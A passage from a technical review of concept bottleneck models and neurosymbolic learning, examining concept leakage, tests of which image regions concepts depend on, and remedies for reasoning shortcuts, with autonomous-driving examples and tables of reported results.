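Concept accuracy hardly changed. Almudévar and colleagues see the lower label accuracy as a sign that the model relies less on information outside its concepts, not as a fault. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best overall to corrected concepts, whereas correcting many concepts in ordinary CBMs increased their error on some photographs.

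The results are much less clear on photographs than on rendered objects. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty removed only about a twentieth of the hidden information, and Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing all of it remains difficult on varied images.

Their measure can also miss the leakage that matters most. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, hidden information about the colours of the wall and floor fell to 2.5%, but the model still named the shape correctly every time. Comparing this accuracy with the roughly 30% that the concepts allow shows that the values were still passing on the label.

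### The case for allowing some

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage is often too inaccurate to use. It proposes allowing "benign" leakage, in which the additional information supplies what the named concepts lack for predicting the label and is separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept. In the driving example, a model could store whether a pedestrian is present next to its "red light" value, as long as correcting "red light" leaves that information intact.

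To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error after all concepts have been replaced by their true values. He proves that, under some assumptions, minimising this term achieves the first condition. He doesn't prove that it achieves the second, but expects this to follow from simplicity bias, because it is simpler to read a concept from the place where corrections change it than to encode it again elsewhere.

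His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the new training term and 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept quality, and its accuracy rose further when he corrected its concepts. He also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two independently trained CBMs with different random starts (4.5). Without the new term, only 2.0 matched.

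The overlap shows that both models rely on similar named concepts, but it doesn't show how much the unnamed values contribute, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. This model also keeps the additional information in separate, unnamed values, so it is not leakage in the sense of a concept value that carries information beyond the concept. Other experiments are closer to testing that kind of leakage. Models that pass on logits or a list of numbers for each concept also responded well to corrections, but only with the new term.

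However, a good response to corrections is weaker evidence than it appears. Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which use the image to compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the list that matches the truth. On two of five datasets, they found that the matching list carried more information about the label than the other list, probably because training had included corrections. In a driving model of this kind, confirming that there is no red light might select a list that also encodes the pedestrian, and the action would improve because of the information about the pedestrian rather than the red light.

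### What would decide between them

Both sides accept that removing leakage lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, storing the missing information in a separate unnamed value so that it doesn't leak into the named ones, which is close to the design of Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment. The open questions are whether named values can safely carry additional information, and whether an accurate decision that the concepts only partly explain is better than a less accurate one that they explain fully.

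Rule-labelled scenes could answer the first question, because the experimenter knows exactly what is missing. Researchers could remove "person" from SDD-OIA, train both kinds of model on the remaining 20 concepts, and check three predictions of the benign view:

- The model exceeds the honest ceiling, and the additional information matches the pedestrians recorded in the data files.
- True corrections to the other concepts, in any order and number, never make the car drive towards a pedestrian.
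- Both results hold on new scenes in which pedestrians appear together with different concepts than in training.

The second prediction is the most doubtful, because Verghese and colleagues found that most correction orders did at least slight harm at some point, even in models trained to predict well after full correction. If the predictions failed for models that store the information in named values but held for models with a separate value, that would favour using a separate value. If they failed for both, the case for removing leakage would be much stronger.

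The answer to the second question depends on what the model is for, so no experiment can settle it. In the example with only "red light", the model without leakage drives on in every scene with a pedestrian and no red light, which would be unacceptable in a car. The leaking model stops in most of those scenes, but an investigator could not tell why. Adding "pedestrian" to the list of concepts would avoid both problems, so the choice between the two models matters mainly when information is impossible to name or too expensive to label.

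## Checking which part of the image a concept depends on

Correcting concept values by hand cannot show that the "pedestrian" value depends on the stripes of a zebra crossing if every pedestrian in the footage is on one. A tester has to either work out which pixels influence the value or change the image and see whether the value changes.

### Maps of influential pixels

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel's brightness changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at small steps from a baseline image, such as random noise, to the real one.

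Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied all three methods to CBMs trained on the bird photographs with 112 concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and no method highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The models had predicted these concepts correctly on photographs from their training set. Independently trained CBMs did no better than jointly trained ones, so the species label's influence on concept training cannot be the only cause.

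This evidence is a few example maps, with no count of how often maps miss the right part. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to CBMs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often have similar maps. For one photograph of a sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill looked alike. Someone who saw only the map for the striped breast might wrongly conclude that the model had singled out the breast.

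Even a map that looks right is weak evidence that an extractor has learned the intended concept. In a scene with only a red light, the extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights should produce a "red light" map that highlights the lamp, just as a correct extractor would. The fault appears only in the map for a scene with a pedestrian. A gradient also measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing the whole pedestrian.

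The result can also depend on how the map is made. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, used gradient maps and counterfactual maps to measure how much a network's map changes between a real driving image and its synthetic copy. A counterfactual map marks the pixels that a search alters to shift the network's output. The two methods ranked the image pairs similarly for a network that finds drivable road (rank correlation 0.87), but hardly agreed for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). When the researchers replaced all the steering network's trained weights with random ones, its counterfactual map still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original, so part of the map reflected the image rather than what the network had learned.

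Some maps do track what a model uses. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a misleading cue at eleven rates, from 0% to 100%, so that classifiers came to rely on it instead of the real concepts. As they relied more on the cue, the paper's own method gave the real concepts less influence, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. But this check required changing the images, and a tester can do that without a map.

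### Hiding the object

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered the part of the image that shows a concept and measured how much the concept's predicted value changed. They then repeated the measurement for the same concept while covering a part that belongs to a different one. If the prediction depends on the right part of the image, it should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

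The experiments used three kinds of images: drawings with a triangle or a square at each position, the bird photographs, and everyday scenes from the COCO dataset with ten objects as concepts. On the birds, a black mask covered every point within 30% of the image's width from a body part's centre, except points closer to another part. On COCO, the mask covered the object's bounding box. The table gives the average change in a concept's value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

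| Model | Shapes: own part hidden | Shapes: other part hidden | Birds: own part hidden | Birds: other part hidden | COCO: own object hidden | COCO: other object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
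| CBM without concept labels | – | – | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |

In the bird images, hiding the tail changed the prediction of a tail concept hardly more than hiding another part did. Raman and colleagues report a difference of 4.7% for the ordinary CBM, which matches the table only as a relative difference, because the absolute difference is 0.006. Masks in the average colour of the training images gave the same pattern as black masks, so the result does not depend on the masks being black. Even large masks over the tail barely changed confident predictions about the tail.

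The small numbers are less striking than they look, because they measure changes in a concept's value, and the value of a concept that is already false can hardly fall. Raman and colleagues instead interpret them as a loss of accuracy of at most 15%. At each position in the drawings, one of the two concepts is true, so a perfect extractor that answers "neither" for a hidden shape would score 0.5, the same as the ordinary CBM. The 112 bird concepts form 28 groups, such as the possible colours of the wing. If about one concept per group is true, the maximum score for the birds is roughly 0.25. The stronger evidence is that the two columns for the birds are almost equal.

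In the drawings, the result also depended on how the image was changed. The ordinary CBM passed the masking test, but a search that could choose any pixel values outside a shape's own area moved the concept's value by the full 1.000. The shapes were independent of one another, so the training data contained no misleading cue. Such a search finds patterns that an attacker could use, whereas a mask comes closer to testing what the concept depends on in ordinary images.

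Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic CBMs partly because the search moved their values less, by 0.724 and 0.635. The masking results for the drawings count against this recommendation, because both models reacted almost as much to the wrong shape as to the right one.

### Labels that reward looking elsewhere

Giving every bird of a species the same concept labels encourages this fault, because a model must predict a tail's colour even when the tail is out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these shared labels match annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. The CBM they tested reached 95% concept accuracy on the shared labels. A model that detected only visible features would score much lower, so the CBM must partly infer the concepts from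 the species.

To find out which part of the image such a model uses, they built one that computes each concept from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. They checked whether the patch with the highest value was near the named body part. With shared labels, this was true for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to infer the rest of the bird. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The labels therefore affect which part of the image the model uses, but even with labels for each photograph, the patch was near the named part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

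Saralajew and colleagues also repeated the masking test by blurring the named part. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's value by 0.034, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Because the concept's value barely changed, a person reading the concepts would not see why the prediction had changed.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against concluding from such datasets that CBMs cannot use the right features. SDD-OIA avoids this problem because its concept labels describe individual scenes.

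### The same scene with and without one object

A mask hides an object but leaves an unnatural patch, and the model may react to the patch. A scene generator can instead remove the object and render what was behind it. A possible test for SDD-OIA would have four steps:

1. Choose a saved scene that contains a pedestrian.
2. Delete the pedestrian from the list of objects, and keep the camera, the lighting and everything else.
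3. Render the scene again and update its true concepts.
4. Run the extractor on both images and record which concept values change.

Repeating this over many scenes gives a flip rate for each pair of concepts:

F_ij = share of scene pairs in which removing the object for concept i changes the rounded value of concept j

If a predictor has learned concept i as intended, F_ii is 1 and F_ij is 0 for every unrelated concept j. Some concepts are related by definition. For example, if a pedestrian is the only obstacle, removing the pedestrian should make "clear" true. Turning a red light green changes two concepts, so the tester should remove the whole traffic light instead.

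The table lists the flips implied by the definitions of three extractors. The extractor with the reasoning shortcut outputs "red light" for either a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The extractor with the input shortcut recognises red lights correctly but outputs "pedestrian" whenever there is a zebra crossing. Every scene contains a crossing before the edit.

| Edit | Intended concepts | Reasoning shortcut | Input shortcut |
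|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian, no red light present | "pedestrian" flips | "red light" flips | nothing flips |
| Remove the pedestrian, red light present | "pedestrian" flips | nothing flips | nothing flips |
| Remove the red light, no pedestrian present | "red light" flips | "red light" flips | "red light" flips |
| Remove the red light, pedestrian present | "red light" flips | nothing flips | "red light" flips |
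| Remove the zebra crossing, pedestrian stays | nothing flips | nothing flips | "pedestrian" flips |

Removing a red light from a scene without pedestrians doesn't help the tester distinguish the three extractors, because they all respond in the same way. The first edit distinguishes all three. The tester can use the last edit to identify the misleading cue, but only if they already suspect the crossing. Otherwise, they could remove the objects near the pedestrian one at a time.

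For the two-concept stop rule, these removals would catch all 26 wrong concept assignments that fit the labels, while correcting single concepts catches only 15. To fit the labels, the extractor must output "neither" for an empty scene. If adding a pedestrian or a red light then changes only the matching concept's value, whether or not the other object is present, the extractor must be right for all four combinations of the two objects.

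Comparing predicted concepts with true ones would also find those 26, without any edits. The edits are more useful for finding input shortcuts, because they separate features that always occur together in the original images. They can also reveal leakage if the tester records the values before rounding. In the earlier leakage example, removing the pedestrian lowers the "red light" value from 0.30 to 0.02 without changing the rounded value.

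The edited scene must still resemble the training scenes. If every crossing in those scenes had a pedestrian on it, the model could respond oddly to an empty crossing because it was never trained on one. Adding an unrelated object, such as a tree, would show how much editing itself changes the values.

### Encoding a cue and depending on it

A network encodes a cue if a tester can read the cue from its activations, and it depends on the cue if changing the cue changes the output. A driving network may encode zebra crossings because they help it locate the lane, even if they don't affect its "pedestrian" value. A classifier trained on the activations would detect the crossings, and a tester might wrongly report that the "pedestrian" value relies on them as an input shortcut.

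*Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) uses experiments to separate whether a network represents a cue from whether it relies on it. The study searched a network trained on biased images for visual patterns that carried a misleading cue, then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the bias. The patterns were still distinguishable in the second network. In the biased network, weakening them changed how much the predictions relied on them. Finding a pattern inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it.

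Failing to find a pattern is not conclusive either. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a cue can affect the output before a simple linear classifier can read it from the activations. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) warn in *ICON Decomposition* that tests of whether a layer encodes a concept also flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with one another.

The steering experiment by Safaei and colleagues shows how to test dependence on driving images. They trained two copies of a steering network on images with a small added patch. In the first copy's images, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering angle, and the copy learned to use it. The second copy's patches were uninformative, so it had to keep using the road. When the researchers varied the road and left the patch alone, the first copy's output hardly changed, and it followed the angle encoded in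 the patch with a correlation of 0.99. When they set the patch to match the original network's output, both copies agreed with that network equally well, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them.

In a concept-based predictor, the same kind of edit shows whether the "pedestrian" concept depends on the pedestrian in the image. Testing whether the predicted action depends on that concept still requires changing the concept's value.

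### From rendered scenes to real roads

A flip test may give different results on rendered and real scenes, because a network can use different evidence in each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, compared 2,126 real driving images from the KITTI dataset with synthetic copies from Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduce the same camera positions. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would push a network's output towards a target. They used a separate network to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or sky, then averaged the pixel changes within each class and compared the averages between the real image and its copy.

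The researchers applied this method to three networks, one each for steering, drivable road and lane lines. On synthetic images, the steering network appeared to rely more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. This finding is tentative because, in a check of 50 synthetic images, the search on the steering network typically ended 0.40 away from its target, five times the researchers' reference value of 0.08. The changed pixels may therefore not be the ones that determine the steering.

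In the longer follow-up, Safaei and colleagues used ten image generators to make synthetic copies of 96 real images. If similar outputs implied similar evidence, agreement between the outputs should correlate strongly and negatively with the distance between the maps. The correlations were weak: +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable road and −0.09 for lane lines. In 14.8% of comparisons, the copy looked convincing and gave a similar output, but the evidence had shifted. That is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated. The 96 images come from three scenes, and the weak agreement between map methods limits how precisely the shift can be measured.

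Both papers study ordinary perception networks that output a steering angle or mark areas of the image. Their "concepts" are classes of pixels supplied by another network, so the results do not show whether a "pedestrian" unit still represents pedestrians in real images. The results do give a reason to test this directly, because a model could output similar actions on rendered and real scenes even if the unit did not.

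How well a test result on rendered images carries over to real ones probably depends on the type of shortcut. The rules and labels allow the same reasoning shortcuts whether the training images are rendered or real. Input shortcuts are harder to predict, because a model that passes the test on rendered crossroads may still learn to detect pedestrians from street lighting or wet pavements when it is trained on real footage.

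To check a model on real images, researchers could park a car on a closed road and photograph the same view with and without a person in front of it. They could build a rendered copy of the scene and compare the flips between the real and rendered pairs. A few dozen such pairs would cover far fewer situations than a generator, but they would show whether the extractor responds to a real pedestrian as it does to a rendered one.

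## Which remedies restore the intended concepts

In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the extractor's architecture. They list ten remedies, each acting on one of these causes. Researchers have tried four of the ten on BDD-OIA (concept labels, prototypes, an entropy term and concept values inferred from the rules), and according to the overview, none prevented every shortcut. The other six have not been tested on BDD-OIA.

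When the training data contain every concept combination, 27 maps from true to learned concepts fit the stop rule's labels, and only one is correct. The table shows how many still fit after each remedy, as an indication of what the remedy can achieve in principle.

| Remedy | Cause it acts on | Maps that fit | A fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27 | pedestrians reported as red lights |
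| Extra label "may proceed in an emergency" | rules | 4 | a red light added to every scene with a pedestrian |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | objective | 9 | lone red lights reported as pedestrians |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian or only a red light | objective | 3 | red lights missed when there is also a pedestrian |
| Rebuilding the image from the concepts | objective | 6 | pedestrians and red lights swapped |
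| Separate networks for the person and the traffic light | architecture | 1 | none |

Combining remedies can help. The emergency label and image rebuilding together leave two maps. Adding concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian then rules out the wrong one.

### Adding rules, tasks or scenes

Developers can edit the rules so that two concepts are no longer interchangeable. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights never occur together. A model that reports every pedestrian as a red light breaks this rule whenever someone walks in front of a car that has a green light. However, a flexible extractor can still satisfy the rule by leaving out the green light in exactly those scenes. The edit therefore works only if the extractor reports green lights correctly and the training data include such scenes.

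A gentler version makes some combinations unlikely without forbidding them. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) does this by adding general background knowledge to the training objective as a soft prior over the hidden concepts. Such a prior cannot separate pedestrians from red lights if the background knowledge is the same for both.

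Editing the rules requires expertise but no annotation. It isn't always possible, because some rules, such as those of addition, are fixed. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, shortcuts arise from symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights. The same research produced a program that checks whether a set of rules leaves only the intended assignment, so developers can test an edit before training.

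Training on several tasks that share concepts has the same effect as joining their rules, but each task needs its own labels and some tasks help more than others. In an example from the overview, a network reads single digits and is trained on two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. The table shows how many ways of reading the four digits fit each set of labels.

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
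|---|---|
| Sum | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All three | 1 |

For these two pairs, a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the sum and the product together leave only the correct reading.

More varied data can also remove shortcuts. If the training set for sums also contains 5 with 5 and 5 with 3, only the correct reading fits, because the sum of 10 determines the 5 and the other digits follow from it. The SDD-OIA generator could similarly render missing combinations, whereas someone would have to find them in real footage. But extra scenes cannot remove the stop rule's 26 shortcuts, which fit even complete data.

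### Labelling the concepts

Concept supervision is the most direct remedy, and it helped DeepProbLog considerably on BDD-OIA. But in the worst case, annotators would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible extractor can be right on the labelled combinations and wrong on the rest.

Since that is impossible for 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues advise using labels for the distinctions that matter, such as pedestrian or red light, rather than for the type of obstacle.

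A foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, can also save labour by supplying the labels. Debole and colleagues compared expert labels on three sets of images with labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO (which locates described objects) and LLaVA-Phi3 (which answers questions about images). Each cell gives precision, the share of the model's positive labels that were correct, followed by recall, the share of true cases that it found.

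| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did worst on the rendered objects, although these have simple concepts such as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that synthetic images differ too much from the models' training data. This would also be a problem for SDD-OIA, which is consistent with how poorly Chen and colleagues' vision-language model did there before training.

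Models trained on poor concept annotations learned poor concepts, and their label accuracy often did not show it. On the rendered objects, a model trained on CLIP's scores reached a label F1 of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on expert annotations, but its concept score was 0.31, against 0.99 for the CBM. On the birds, a model trained on Grounding DINO's much better annotations had a concept score of 0.79, against 0.91 with expert annotations.

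Debole and colleagues describe their concept score as the area under the ROC curve, but the numbers make more sense as the area under a precision-recall curve. Guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5, so most of their models would be far worse than guessing if the scores were ROC areas. Under a precision-recall curve, guessing scores about the share of images in which a concept is true. For the birds, that share is roughly a quarter, and two of the models trained on foundation-model labels scored exactly 0.25.

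Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models than these may annotate better. Before using any of them on driving footage, developers could have people label a few hundred frames and measure the model's agreement with those labels separately for each concept, since a model with high average agreement could still miss most pedestrians.

### One labelled example per concept

Prototype methods need far fewer labels. The developer provides one or a few labelled examples of each concept value, and the network converts them into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The average embedding for a value is its prototype. A new image gets the value whose prototype is closest to the image's embedding. Closer prototypes give their values higher probabilities. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, their values get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

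*Right for the Right Reasons* proves that a single labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as far as full concept supervision does. The proof assumes that the embeddings of images of the same concept form a separate cluster. That is plausible for single handwritten digits, but a dashcam frame shows a pedestrian, several cars and a traffic light at once, so two frames with pedestrians may have little else in common.

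The method in that paper still needs a loss function designed for each task. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, replace it with one procedure for all tasks, called Soft-PNet:

1. Before training, a solver or generator produces a stock of concept combinations that satisfy the rules.
2. For each training image, the method keeps several combinations that give the correct label.
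3. It weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and a random search tries out replacements.
4. It trains the network towards the weighted average of these combinations.

For a driving frame labelled "stop", the candidates would be "red light", "pedestrian" and "both". All three are consistent with the rules, but comparing the frame with the prototypes can favour "pedestrian" if the frame resembles the labelled pedestrian more than the labelled red light.

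The researchers tested Soft-PNet on sums of two digits, on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards and on patterns of coloured shapes. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with one labelled example per concept for the two prototype methods.

| Task | Measure | No prototypes | Earlier prototype method | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | concepts | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Digit sums | labels | 5.1% | 73.8% | 93.0% |
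| Sudoku | concepts | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Sudoku | labels | 75.8% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| Patterns | concepts | – | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Patterns | labels | – | 83.8% | 81.6% |

The digit test used only pairs of one even and one odd digit, which did not occur in training. Some runs of the earlier prototype method failed on these pairs, while Soft-PNet did better and varied much less between runs. On the other two tasks, the methods performed about equally well, but Soft-PNet trained faster (21.5 seconds per pass through the Sudoku data, against 43.4).

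Sudoku shows why even one example helps so much. A 4×4 board stays valid if someone swaps any two digits throughout, so the rules allow 4! = 24 ways of naming the digits. Four labelled images, one of each digit, are enough to choose between them.

In a further test on Sudoku, keeping only one candidate combination per board lowered accuracy more than removing the prototypes did. Digit accuracy fell to 73.0% and board accuracy to 50.6%, compared with 90.0% and 59.9% without prototypes. Galván-López and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this test that the prototypes contribute most. The version "without prototypes" probably still learned from the labelled images in some other way, because a network without any labelled digits would name the digits correctly only by luck.

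None of these experiments used driving data, and the researchers list BDD-OIA as future work. The only evidence on driving so far is the overview's entry for prototypes on BDD-OIA, which reports that they did not prevent every shortcut.

### Remedies that need no concept labels

A reconstruction penalty is one of several remedies that discourage a model from merging concepts. It trains a second network to rebuild the image from the concept values. If the extractor reports both pedestrians and traffic lights as "red light", the second network lacks the information to draw the right one. If the extractor swaps the two concepts, however, the network can still rebuild the image by learning to draw a pedestrian for "red light". The second network also makes training slower and harder. Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for BDD-OIA, where the network would have to rebuild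 whole street scenes.

Contrastive training requires fewer resources. It alters each image slightly, for example by shifting it, and rewards the extractor for giving both versions the same concepts and other images different ones. It has no formal guarantee, and the alterations must not change the meaning. Mirroring, a common alteration for photographs, would turn a left-turn lane into a right-turn lane. The method also treats two driving frames with the same true concepts as different images, so it can train the extractor to give them different concepts.

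The entropy term, which discourages constant concept values, is the easiest remedy to add, but a model can satisfy it by swapping concepts or by spreading its predictions at random. Smoothing rules out confident shortcuts by preventing extreme concept probabilities, but a model can still divide its probability evenly between two wrong combinations of concepts. Smoothing also conflicts with concept supervision and reconstruction, which both reward definite concept values.

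Abductive learning uses the rules to infer a plausible concept combination from the label, then trains the extractor on it. For "stop", it has to choose among the same three candidates as Soft-PNet, but without a labelled example to guide the choice, so it may not pick the true one.

Changes to the architecture limit what the extractor can learn. If one network receives only the person and another only the traffic light, a pedestrian can no longer influence "red light", and the stop rule has no shortcuts left. In a street scene, however, an object detector must first cut out the objects, and its errors carry over to the concepts. A detector that distinguishes people from traffic lights has also learned that distinction from labels, so the remedy moves the need for concept labels to an earlier stage.

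Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the rules connect to the network instead. They encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that such design choices are critical to reducing shortcuts. But if several concept assignments fit the rules and labels equally well, a different encoding can only influence which of them training finds.

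### When the model also learns the rule

In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether these remedies still work when the inference layer is learned. They used three tasks without driving data: predicting the sum of two digits, whether that sum is odd, and the class of a rendered scene with two to four objects. All models processed each digit or object separately. The table compares DeepProbLog, which had the true rule, with a CBM that had to learn it. Neither received concept labels. Rule F1 measures how well the learned inference layer predicts the label from the true concepts.

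| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum | CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Odd or even | CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Rendered objects | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Rendered objects | CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Processing the digits separately removes all shortcuts from the sum task, and both models learned it properly. Separate processing was not enough on the other two tasks.

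Bortolotti and colleagues then added reconstruction, entropy and contrastive training, separately and together, to the CBM and to a version of DeepProbLog that learns its rule. They also varied the share of concept labels. More concept labels improved every score. The other remedies improved neither the concepts nor the rule, and the only visible benefit was that contrastive training led the models to use more of the ten digit values.

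Even when the rule is known, a model that never reads two different digits as the same one can still reorder the even digits among themselves, reorder the odd ones, and swap the two groups without changing whether the sum is odd. That leaves 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 ways of reading the digits.

With a learned rule, such a reordering would be harmless because the inference layer can undo it, so the failure on the digits must have another cause. A model can use all ten values and still not separate the digits, for instance if it divides the even digits among five values by handwriting style. Contrastive training may encourage this, since it treats any two images as different, even if both show a 4.

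Bortolotti and colleagues tested how much supervision a CBM needs, using the version of the odd-or-even task in which no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. They supplied either none or all of two kinds of labels: concept labels for the images, and rule labels, which train the inference layer on true digits and the correct answer.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs | Rule F1, new pairs |
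|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Only the model trained with both concept labels and rule labels could handle new pairs. It did not learn the right rule when given only concept labels, and rule labels alone were not enough for it to learn the right concepts. There are no results for partial labelling, so the experiment does not show how few labels would have been enough.

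Even the fully supervised model scored only 0.69 on new pairs when it received the true digits, compared with 0.97 when it used its own predicted digits. Its inference layer may depend on information in the soft values that the true digits lack, which would be leakage. The rule score also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.27).

For a driving CBM, the comparable step would be to train the inference layer on true concepts and actions as well. This requires no further labels if concept labels are already available. With SDD-OIA, the rules can also supply the correct actions for concept combinations that no rendered scene contains.

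### Low confidence where concepts are ambiguous

If labels are too expensive and the other remedies leave shortcuts in place, a model can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues developed for this purpose in 2024, trains several extractors that all predict the right action but differ as much as possible in the concepts they predict, and averages their predictions.

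Suppose one extractor labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another labels both as "pedestrian". For a scene with only a pedestrian, averaging their outputs gives each label a probability of 0.5. Both lead to "stop", so the action remains certain. If the two extractors agree on green lights, that concept keeps its high confidence.

BEARS trains the extractors one after another. Extractor number t maximises

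log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ × KL(pₜ ‖ average of p₁ to pₜ) + γ₂ × H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is its distribution over concept combinations, and KL measures how far that distribution is from the average of all extractors so far. H is entropy, so the last term rewards uncertainty within a single extractor. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ control how much each term counts. In theory, the ensemble might need as many members as there are maps that fit, but 5 to 10 were enough in the experiments. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

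The researchers judged the result by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 95% confident in 100 predictions and 60 of them are correct, the gap is 0.35. The table shows the error for the concepts in BDD-OIA, averaged over five runs. All four methods use DeepProbLog without concept labels.

| Method | All concepts jointly | Forward and stop | Right | Left |
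|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Probabilistic concept extractor | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BEARS | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

DeepProbLog alone was almost completely confident in concepts that were mostly wrong. BEARS removed most of this overconfidence within each group of concepts, but much less of it for all 21 concepts jointly. The ordinary ensemble helped little, probably because its training did not encourage its members to learn different concepts that satisfy the same rules.

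A model can have a low calibration error without identifying which concepts are ambiguous. If a concept is true in 2% of frames, a model that always gives it a probability of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but never detects it. An experiment with digit sums is better evidence. Marconato and colleagues chose training pairs whose labels determined only the digit 0. BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, while the other methods were confident about most of them. This check isn't possible on BDD-OIA because nobody knows which of its concepts the annotators' labels determine.

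BEARS is less successful when the model must also learn the rule. In the 2025 trials, a version with a learned inference layer had a concept F1 of 0.30 and a rule F1 of 0.36 on the odd-or-even task. On plain sums, which have no shortcuts, it had the lowest label F1 of all the models, at 0.76. Pushing the ensemble members to disagree seems to do harm when a task has no shortcuts.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* uses a single model for the same purpose, so developers do not have to choose an ensemble size. According to the 2026 overview, the model's calibration and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar data match or exceed those of BEARS.

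### Using the uncertainty to choose labels

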